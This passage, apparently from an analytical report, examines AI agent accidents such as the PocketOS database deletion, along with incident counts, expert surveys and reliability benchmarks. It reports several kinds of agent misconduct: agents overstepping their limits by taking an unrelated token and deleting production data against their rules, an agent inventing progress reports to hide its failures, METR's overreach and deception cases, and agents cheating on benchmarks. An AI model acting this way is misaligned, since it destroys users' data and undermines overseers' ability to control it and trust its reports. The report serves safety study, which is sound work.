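Later reports confused the dates and the length of the outage. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April 2026 about the previous afternoon, so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April, which is also the date in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. The service was down for less than 30 hours, although Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time that had passed since the deletion without an answer from Railway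 about recovery. His customers were already working again by then, with gaps in their data.

The missing data was restored on the Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both described a restoration within 30 minutes of getting in touch. The 30 minutes started later than Crane's first alert, since Crane had written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and quoted a reply from him. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". The OECD's entry, which has an AI-generated summary, still lists significant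 data loss. Full recovery seems more likely, since Crane had been attacking Railway in public and would have had good reason to complain about any records still missing.

PocketOS could not have counted on that outcome. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee answered another customer about a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier.

The employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in Railway's dashboard. So Railway's staff knew about this difference before the accident. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the agent's command had made them look unavailable.

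Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". For safety purposes, though, the agent had that access as soon as it could read the file. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab answered that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he conceded that the process for creating a token had not made the choice obvious.

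Each of them is partly right. A token that worked only in staging would have protected the production database. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production might still have allowed deletion. The tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where commands can run more than which commands can run. The exception he gives is a login scheme for outside applications, in which users grant specific permissions.

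Crane says that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and that its agents have a record of violating them. Days later, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

The first two of the three questions have fairly clear answers. Nobody intended the harm, and the agent was still trying to complete its task, even if deleting a volume went far beyond what anyone had asked. The third question is difficult. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent may have treated the rule as irrelevant. Or it may have lost track of the rule, or recognised that the rule's purpose covered this case and deleted the volume anyway. Taking a token from an unrelated file looks more like working around an obstacle than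 misreading something.

This was probably an accident, possibly with some misalignment. Nothing published suggests that the agent had identified the volume as production data, so the destruction of the live database looks like an error. But deleting even a staging volume without permission may count as misalignment. The AI Incident Database files the case as unintentional and under "Lack of capability or robustness", but a machine made that classification, and the entry rests on press reports.

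### Lecture notes and a television season

In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*). Claude had found one wrong page reference and had not yet edited anything. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV.

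As far as anyone can tell, this was an accident. Renumbering pages does not require deleting files, and nobody has described a rule that the agent ignored. The cause of the deletion is unknown. The agent reported it without being asked and correctly said that the files had not yet been restored, which gave Baude the chance to act.

The Swedish case is much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the production team had to edit the whole season again. This is the only one of the five cases in which the lost work was not recovered.

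TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Its programme director had already said that no agent had acted independently, but also that it was unclear what had happened. The sources' account and the broadcaster's may not conflict, since a person could have pointed an agent at the wrong folder. But TV4 has kept the details private, and nobody has reported what the agent was meant to do. The second and third questions therefore can't be answered for this case, and it is not certain that an agent made an error.

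### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record". In other incidents, the Replit agent wrote that it had made a catastrophic error, and Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through carelessness.

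A language model writes such an answer as it writes any other text, by continuing from what is in its context, which here includes the question, its instructions and usually some record of the session. It can read from the record which commands it ran, but it has no stored account of why unless it wrote down its reasons at the time, so it produces an explanation that fits. When an angry question about a deleted database appears next to a list of broken rules, the reply that fits is an apology that goes through the rules one by one. The PocketOS confession does this and quotes the rules' wording.

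The apology would probably look much the same whatever had happened inside the model. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it three times as likely that the agent overlooked a rule as that it noticed the rule and overrode it. Evidence changes those odds according to how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other:

*new odds = old odds × P(evidence | overlooked) ÷ P(evidence | overrode)*

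If the agent would write the same confession 90% of the time whether it overrode the rule or overlooked it, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at three to one in favour of overlooking. If the investigator also finds a note, written before the deletion, in which the agent mentions the rule and goes ahead, the odds change. If such a note turns up in half of the cases where an agent overrides a rule and in 1% of the cases where it overlooks one, the odds become about 17 to 1 in favour of overriding. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why text written before the act is much stronger evidence than text written after it.

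Parts of an agent's confession can be verified. Anyone with the session log can check the statement "I didn't read Railway's docs," and Abdelwahab confirmed the command and the token's scope from Railway's side. The claim that the agent believed it was deleting only staging data has no such support, and the third question depends mostly on that claim. An agent's statements about the present can also be wrong. Lemkin's agent was mistaken about the rollback, and Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what it said about the database.

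To find the cause, an investigator could restore the system to its state just before the deletion and run the agent many times, changing one thing each time. If the deletions stopped when the volume was clearly labeled "production", the missing label would be a good candidate for the cause. None of the published accounts describes such a test.

### One defence that would have been enough

One working safeguard is enough to stop a sequence of failures like these. The table lists the simplest safeguards that might have done so, along with the fixes the companies announced.

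| Case | What would have blocked the action | What would have limited the loss, or did | Repairs announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No access to the production database from development | Rollback, which worked | Separate databases, better rollback, a planning-only mode |
| AWS | A role without the right to delete the live environment | Keeping the old environment running until the new one worked | Peer review for production access, staff training |
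| PocketOS | A token without the right to delete volumes | A 48-hour delay before deletion | The same delay for the API, including for backups |
| Chicago | Giving the agent copies of the notes | Version history, which worked | None |
| Swedish television | Unclear, since the agent's role is unknown | A working backup | None |

Written instructions did not stop the agents at Replit or PocketOS. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are advisory, and that the systems the agent calls must enforce the limits. That seems right, but these cases don't show that instructions are useless, because the deletions they prevent don't make the news. Software restrictions can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which, he says, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to keep an agent from making changes before approval.

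Human review would have helped at AWS only if the reviewer had noticed that the plan involved deleting a live environment, and some problems are harder to notice. David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. He said a quick review might have missed the problem, and the code would have taken down the production database. The company caught it first, so nobody would count it as an incident.

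Being able to undo a deletion helps in more of these cases than any other safeguard. It would have spared PocketOS two days of missing records and the television team months of editing, and it let Lemkin and Baude recover what was deleted. It also works even if nobody predicted the mistake. It would have helped less at AWS, because the service would still have stopped until someone restored the environment.

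None of the announced repairs changes the underlying model. That is weak evidence about where the fault lay, because Replit and Railway can most easily change the systems they control around the model. Crane stressed that he had been using the most capable and expensive model on offer. A better model might have asked him about the credentials, but a single run cannot show how often Claude Opus 4.6, the model he used, would have asked.

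Crane wanted every destructive command to require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply, such as a code sent by text message. That would break automated scripts that delete volumes through the API, because no person is there to confirm. Railway's delay lets those scripts run as before and gives the owner two days to notice a mistake. A delay works well for stored data, but it would do little for a payment or the opening of a circuit breaker, which take effect immediately and so need a safeguard beforehand.

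## Incident counts and expert estimates

Several organisations have recorded larger numbers of AI incidents, but none of them counts accidents separately or reports how many tasks agents did. Researchers have also asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning far greater harm than a deleted database.

### Two public databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor. Its software groups news articles about an event into one entry. Each entry is labelled an "incident" if harm has happened or a "hazard" if harm is only possible, and the software writes a summary and a reason for the label. Other fields cover the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the OECD's principles for AI. The PocketOS entry lists economic and reputational harm and the principles of safety and robustness. No field records whether anyone wanted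 the harm, so every field could have had the same content if a criminal had wiped the same database.

A single entry can also cover several kinds of event. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) groups breaches that agents caused with attacks that agents sped up, under the label "AI Incident". Counting agent accidents with the monitor would require reading each entry.

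The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event under one number. It comes closer to separating accidents from other incidents, since its PocketOS entry has labels for both intent and type of risk. The risk label comes from a list of 24 risks that MIT researchers drew up from 74 earlier frameworks. The list has separate headings for malicious actors and for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, so in principle readers can use the database to distinguish accidents from misuse and misalignment.

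People apply the headings differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts on the same 24 risks. One expert cited a coding agent that dropped a table from a production database as an example of an AI pursuing its own goals, reasoning that the agent had set itself a subtask that conflicted with what people wanted. By that standard, most agent accidents would be misalignment, since agents routinely divide their work into subtasks. The AI Incident Database filed a very similar event, the PocketOS deletion, under lack of capability.

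### Cyera's 188 cases

Security specialists often classify agent failures with an attacker in mind. In *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, the data security company Cyera complains that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026 assume an attacker. Cyera has tried to count the harm that agents do without one.

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, collected 7,246 public records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, safety research, the security press and online threads about software failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and group them. Their team then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand, but they don't say how often the reviewers overruled the model.

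Under Cyera's own definitions, the resulting figures don't nest as neatly as press accounts suggest. For example, RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, narrows 7,246 records to 344 that concerned companies, then to 137 with real damage and 65 with deleted data.

| Number | What it counts | Which larger group it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 7,246 | Unique public records of AI incidents, September 2023 to May 2026 | None |
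| 344 | Verified cases of "agent-inflicted damage" relevant to companies | The 7,246 |
| 188 | Cases in which an autonomous AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker | The 344 |
| 137 | Cases with a damaged system, lost money or unauthorised actions in the user's name | Presumably the 344 |
| 65 | Cases in which an agent deleted or wiped something | The 137 |

The 137 damage cases are one of three categories. The other two are weak access control or bypassed safeguards, with 59 cases, and exposed data or secrets, with 22. The three categories total 218 cases, which is more than the 188 but fewer than the 344, so some of the damage cases may have involved an attacker. The published figures don't include the overlap between the 137 and the 188. Because the two add up to only 325, there could be no overlap at all, though the examples make that very unlikely.

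The categories' definitions also overlap. A user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency tied to the dollar) between two of the user's accounts when it was only supposed to close one trading position. Halamish and Tokarev discuss this under access control, although their damage category also covers unauthorised actions in the user's name.

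Even the 188 are not a count of accidents. The absence of an attacker shows only that no person intended the harm, not whether the agent recognized that its principal would object. In one example of damage, an agent invented progress reports to hide its failures from its operator, which looks more like misalignment. In another, a Sears chatbot exposed 3.7 million customer records, but Halamish and Tokarev connect the exposure to misconfigured storage or access controls, so the agent may not have made any error.

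Some cases may appear more than once. The corpus has three incidents in which agents stuck in a loop each ran up a $47,000 bill. Halamish and Tokarev call them separate, and they may be, but the identical sums suggest they could be three versions of one story. Several other examples come from user complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, but Railway restored the data.

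These problems could inflate the count, but under-reporting lowers it, probably by much more. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of the cases.

Cyera also has a commercial interest in the result. Its website advertises tools for controlling data and agents, including Agent Guardian, above Halamish and Tokarev's findings. According to RIAMO, Cyera estimated that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but the May 2026 report contains no such estimate.

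There seems to be no academic or official count of agent accidents to set beside Cyera's. The nearest alternatives are surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which security vendors paid for:

- Token Security commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, about two thirds of organisations had a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents within a year.
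- Zenity commissioned another survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In 53% of organisations, agents had exceeded their intended permissions.

These surveys count each company once, whether it had one incident or fifty, and a "security incident" can be an attack. The surveys suggest that trouble with agents is far more common than the few hundred public cases imply, but they don't show how much of it was accidental.

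### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions), and found elements of both in 25 cases. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

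METR's catalogue would not include an agent that caused a blackout by misreading a time zone, however large the blackout. Cyera counts harm that occurs without an attacker, whether or not the agent knew it was overstepping. One event can therefore enter both lists. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's files to free disk space after noting in its reasoning that the colleague wants to keep them, and then reports that nothing is missing. Cyera would count this because the company lost data without an attacker, and METR would count it because the agent knowingly overstepped and deceived its user. If the agent had mistaken the files for duplicates and reported the deletion honestly, only Cyera would count it.

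Cyera's later writing also mixes accidents with misalignment. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* describes a trading agent that misread a request for a small transfer and sent a stranger tokens worth roughly $250,000. Its next example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, which METR called a misalignment incident. The transfer was probably an accident, but Cyera groups the two cases because it believes both needed a check before the agent acted.

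Subtracting METR's cases from Cyera's wouldn't isolate the accidents either, since METR draws on different material. It found 18 of its cases in its own tests of AI models and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how a model behaved in testing and use, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more detail than OpenAI, so the seven-to-one ratio may not reflect how often each company's agents overreach. METR chose the 18 cases from its tests because they looked interesting, out of a larger number that included over 100 solutions obtained by cheating. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

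### The missing denominator

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to companies' adoption of coding agents. That is plausible, but more use is only one of the things that can push up a count:

*public reports = tasks × accidents per task × share of accidents that become public*

Suppose agents do 100 million tasks in a year and have one accident per million tasks, and one accident in ten becomes public. That gives 10 public reports. The next year, agents do a billion tasks and have half as many accidents per task, but one accident in five becomes public because journalists have become interested. That gives 100 public reports, although agents have become twice as reliable. If use and publicity had stayed the same, the tenfold rise in reports would mean that agents were having ten times as many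 accidents per task.

Cyera's total has the same problem. Suppose all 188 cases were accidents and agents did a billion tasks over the period. The rate would be about one accident per 5.3 million tasks if every accident became public, but about one per 53,000 if only one in a hundred did. Nobody has published figures that would narrow this range.

The necessary data exist, at least in part, but different companies hold them:

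- A model's developer can count the commands that its model issues, but often can't tell whether a deleted database was a test copy.
- The maker of a programming tool such as Cursor can count sessions and see which commands users approved.
- The deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do and what the company lost.
- A cloud provider such as Railway can log each deletion and each request to restore data.

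A cloud provider could perhaps produce a useful measure on its own by calculating the share of agents' deletions that customers ask to reverse within 48 hours. This would miss customers who restore their own backups and include some who changed their minds. The provider would also need to be able to tell an agent's commands from those of the person whose account it uses.

An accident rate also depends on which tasks are counted. Including millions of tasks that only summarise email would make agents look safe, but those tasks provide no evidence about agents that can delete databases. A more useful rate would be accidents per task in which the agent had permission to do something irreversible. Comparing this with the same rate for engineers doing similar work would also test Amazon's claim that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

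### What 272 experts expect

Counts of past incidents may be of little use for estimating rare catastrophes, so Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

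Each expert rated only the risks in areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as power failures across several countries.

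The blackout in the switching-order case would not qualify, because a $2 billion loss falls one level lower, under "severe", which covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion. The headline percentages therefore leave out a large class of accidents that most people would consider very serious.

The category closest to accidents is lack of capability or robustness, which Saeri and colleagues define as AI systems failing "to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". They plot its probability in a chart but don't give the percentage in their text. It is not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and lack of capability was not among the five that stayed above 10%, so its probability was between 5% and 10%.

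| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | More than 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

On these figures, the experts consider a catastrophe from unreliable AI less likely than one from weapons and cyberattacks, at least with mitigations. It is unclear whether they also consider it less likely than one from misalignment, because 9% lies within the possible range.

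The comparison also understates accidents, because several other categories include them. Saeri and colleagues' dangerous capabilities category covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. Multi-agent risks include cascading failures, and competitive dynamics include the hurried release of "error-prone systems". These ratings therefore can't provide a total for accidents. Adding up the categories would also be wrong, because they overlap and are not independent, according to the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but the experts did not estimate this combined chance.

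In the written comments, one expert thought unreliability could become catastrophic if fragile AI components supported critical infrastructure or defence systems without a backup. This expert expected stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight to reduce most of the harm to minor or substantial levels. Another said that deployers are mainly responsible for choosing a suitable system, but that developers don't tell them clearly how robust the models are.

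The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors across most risks. Finance and insurance scored high for fraud, for security weaknesses in AI systems and for AI system safety failures. The comment on finance that Saeri and colleagues quote mentions market manipulation and the "regulatory exposure from AI system failures", which are quite different from a market crash that an agent causes by mistake. The ratings are also of little use for judging how vulnerable electricity is, because the survey put utilities in one sector with shops, transport and warehouses.

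Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. The participants also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophes. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms' estimates to within an order of magnitude, but this margin is wide enough to count 10% and 1% as agreement.

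## Experiments that measure how reliably agents behave

In an experiment, unlike in an incident count, researchers know how many tasks an agent attempted, and they can repeat a task to see whether the agent does the same thing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, all released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026.

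The Princeton University researchers left out deliberate attacks and the question of whether a model has the right values, so the failures they studied are close to accidents. In the university's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which they sent to a US standards agency in March, they wrote that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat".

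### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit AI agents. An agent can come across any web page or instruction, and even "failure" is hard to pin down, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. They looked instead for what safety practices in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control have in common, and arrived at four dimensions:

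- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules of its job, and how much harm follows when it does.

In the switching-order case, predictability alone might have prevented the blackout. If the agent had reported low confidence in its expiry times, the dispatcher would have had a reason to check them.

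### How the tests worked

The Princeton group used two existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can rebook or cancel flights or pay refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

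Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions:

- Wording: another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote five paraphrases of each task, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users.
- Faults: each call to a tool had a 0.2 chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Formats: the data and tools stayed the same in substance, but fields had new names and dates and times appeared in other formats.

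A robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% when they are reworded scores 0.9.

The fault test seems to have been milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) would return an error to the agent. If the real test worked this way, it is no surprise that most agents scored close to 1.

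The format test checks for mistakes similar to the switching agent's, but not for that exact mistake. One change turns a departure time of 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM, but the field name still includes the time zone. An agent could pass this test every time and still misread a list that omits the time zone.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its score for outcome consistency on that task is:

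*outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²*

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If the agent solves a task in four runs out of five, the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

An average success rate hides how much this matters. The table assumes that runs are independent.

| Chance of success per run | Succeeds at least once in five | Succeeds all five times | Outcome consistency |
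|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | Over 99.99% | 77% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | Over 99.99% | 95% | 0.96 |

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 80% of them (*p* = 0.8) will almost always succeed at least once in five tries. But a company that needs it to do the same job correctly every day of a five-day week would see at least one failure in about two weeks out of three. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites an older τ-bench result with the same pattern, in which agents that succeeded in 60% of single runs could be only 25% consistent over repeated trials.

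Two agents with the same accuracy can also need quite different precautions. Suppose one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, and the other solves each task 60% of the time. Both are 60% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A deployer can find the 40 tasks the first agent fails and give them to a person, but no task is safe to give the second agent because it could fail any of them.

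However, an agent can behave consistently and still fail most tasks. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page, the March 2024 model solved only 20.5% of the tasks on τ-bench but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency because it kept failing the same ones. It also scored 1.00 for robustness to rewording, since an agent that fails most tasks has little accuracy to lose.

With only five runs, the consistency scores come out somewhat high. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it would score 0.2 on average. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, an earlier version of the study used a mistaken formula that gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five outcomes were not all the same. Consistency figures from before the correction are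 too low, and they still circulate.

The researchers also compared the steps agents took from run to run, and found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. This can be harmless when an agent is answering a question, but an agent that deletes the original before checking that the backup works may lose the data.

### Scoring rare but severe harm

To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run, looked for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised booking changes, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round the airline's policy. Not every violation is an accident, because a customer lying to the agent is closer to misuse. GPT-4o also wasn't instructed to assess whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

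The safety score combines the two judgements:

*safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)*

Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks with an average severity of 0.7, so its score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.55.

Suppose one agent commits a violation of severity 1.0 in 1% of its tasks, and another commits one of severity 0.25 in 4%. Both score 0.99, but the first may have deleted a customer's records, while the second has made small errors that a clerk can correct. A deployer has to look at frequency and severity separately to tell them apart.

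Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, because severe violations are rare and averaging would hide them. Including safety could even raise the score. An agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does something disastrous in one task out of ten would have a safety score of 0.90, which would bring its average up to 0.825. The researchers instead recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

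The severity scale also distinguishes poorly between the most serious accidents. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and the researchers then converted ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 into "low" and everything above 8 into "high". One destroyed database therefore counts as much as four wrong outputs, and a regional blackout could not count for more than the database.

### What the agents scored

The tracker lists these results for the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination measures how well its confidence separates the tasks it solved from those it failed, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

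| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University reports that the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, with consistency at 0.61 and 0.84.

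More accurate agents tend to have higher overall reliability in the tracker's table, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 agents. Reliability rises by roughly 0.026 points for every ten percentage points of accuracy. This increase looks small partly because even the worst agent scores 0.69, which leaves limited room to improve.

Part of the link is built into the formulas. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and always states 80% confidence, without any idea which ones it has failed, would score:

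*1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84*

The three most accurate agents in the table, at 79% to 80%, scored only 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored higher by stating their average success rate every time. This supports the researchers' view that agents are bad at recognising their own failures. It also shows that the score depends on accuracy, although the researchers intended the two to be independent.

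Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, is more useful for preventing accidents because it lets a deployer have the agent pass doubtful cases to a person. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not predict whether they had succeeded, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest discrimination. On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the most recent models.

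Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. Most agents handled technical faults well, but several did noticeably worse when a user rephrased the request.

Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common violations were financial, such as a wrong charge or a refund of the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since ten of the 15 agents in the tracker had an average severity of 0.5 or more.

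### How far the results reach

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do and that they tried only one set of surrounding software for each. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, that they settled the list before running any experiments. GPT-4o can also misjudge a violation. Some earlier GAIA results involved cheating, because agents could find the answers in a file or online until the researchers blocked access to them.

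A difference in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also complicates the comparison between old and new models. The researchers set it to zero wherever they could, which they warn may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer the setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults. Several of the newer models are reasoning models, and some of their inconsistency may come from this difference.

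For accidents, the most serious limit is the small number of runs. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 ordinary runs of τ-bench per agent. Even if an agent broke no rules in any of them and the runs were independent, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An experiment of this size can identify agents that break rules often, but a deployer can't use it to learn whether a destructive error happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a million.

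Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have warned of the database deletion by Replit's agent, for example by testing whether the agent still followed the rule against deleting the database when its instructions changed. That is plausible, but they did not test Replit's agent, and τ-bench has no production database to delete. Someone would have had to build a test for that danger beforehand.

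### Half the time, or four times in five

METR measures the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2026, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks at least 16 hours long, and 80% of the time on tasks 3 hours 6 minutes long. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the first figure is a lower bound, at least five times the second.

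If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, as in the simple *pⁿ* calculation, a model that succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting about 5 hours. The measured task length for 80% success is shorter, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

Few companies would let an agent change live systems unattended if it failed one time in five. Extrapolating from the 80% figure with the same simple assumption gives a task length of about 8 minutes at 99% success and less than a minute at 99.9%. This extrapolation goes far beyond METR's measurements, so the true lengths could be quite different. METR also counts failed tasks, not accidents. Still, the 16-hour figure is a poor guide to how long an agent can safely work without supervision.

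### Agents that repair computer services

Some newer benchmarks give agents the kind of work that went wrong at Amazon Web Services. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. The test software introduces faults into a set of services, and the agent has to notice each fault, find its source and repair it. A repair counts only if the agent finishes it before the test software removes the fault.

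The benchmark also measures "intervention risk", the share of an agent's actions that go too far:

*risk = (actions outside the incident's scope + attempts at forbidden actions) ÷ (actions carried out + attempts at forbidden actions)*

Forbidden actions include reading protected secrets and deleting the namespace, the area that holds all the services under test. If an agent carries out 48 actions, three of them on services the incident did not affect, and also attempts two forbidden actions, its intervention risk is (3 + 2) ÷ (48 + 2), or 10%.

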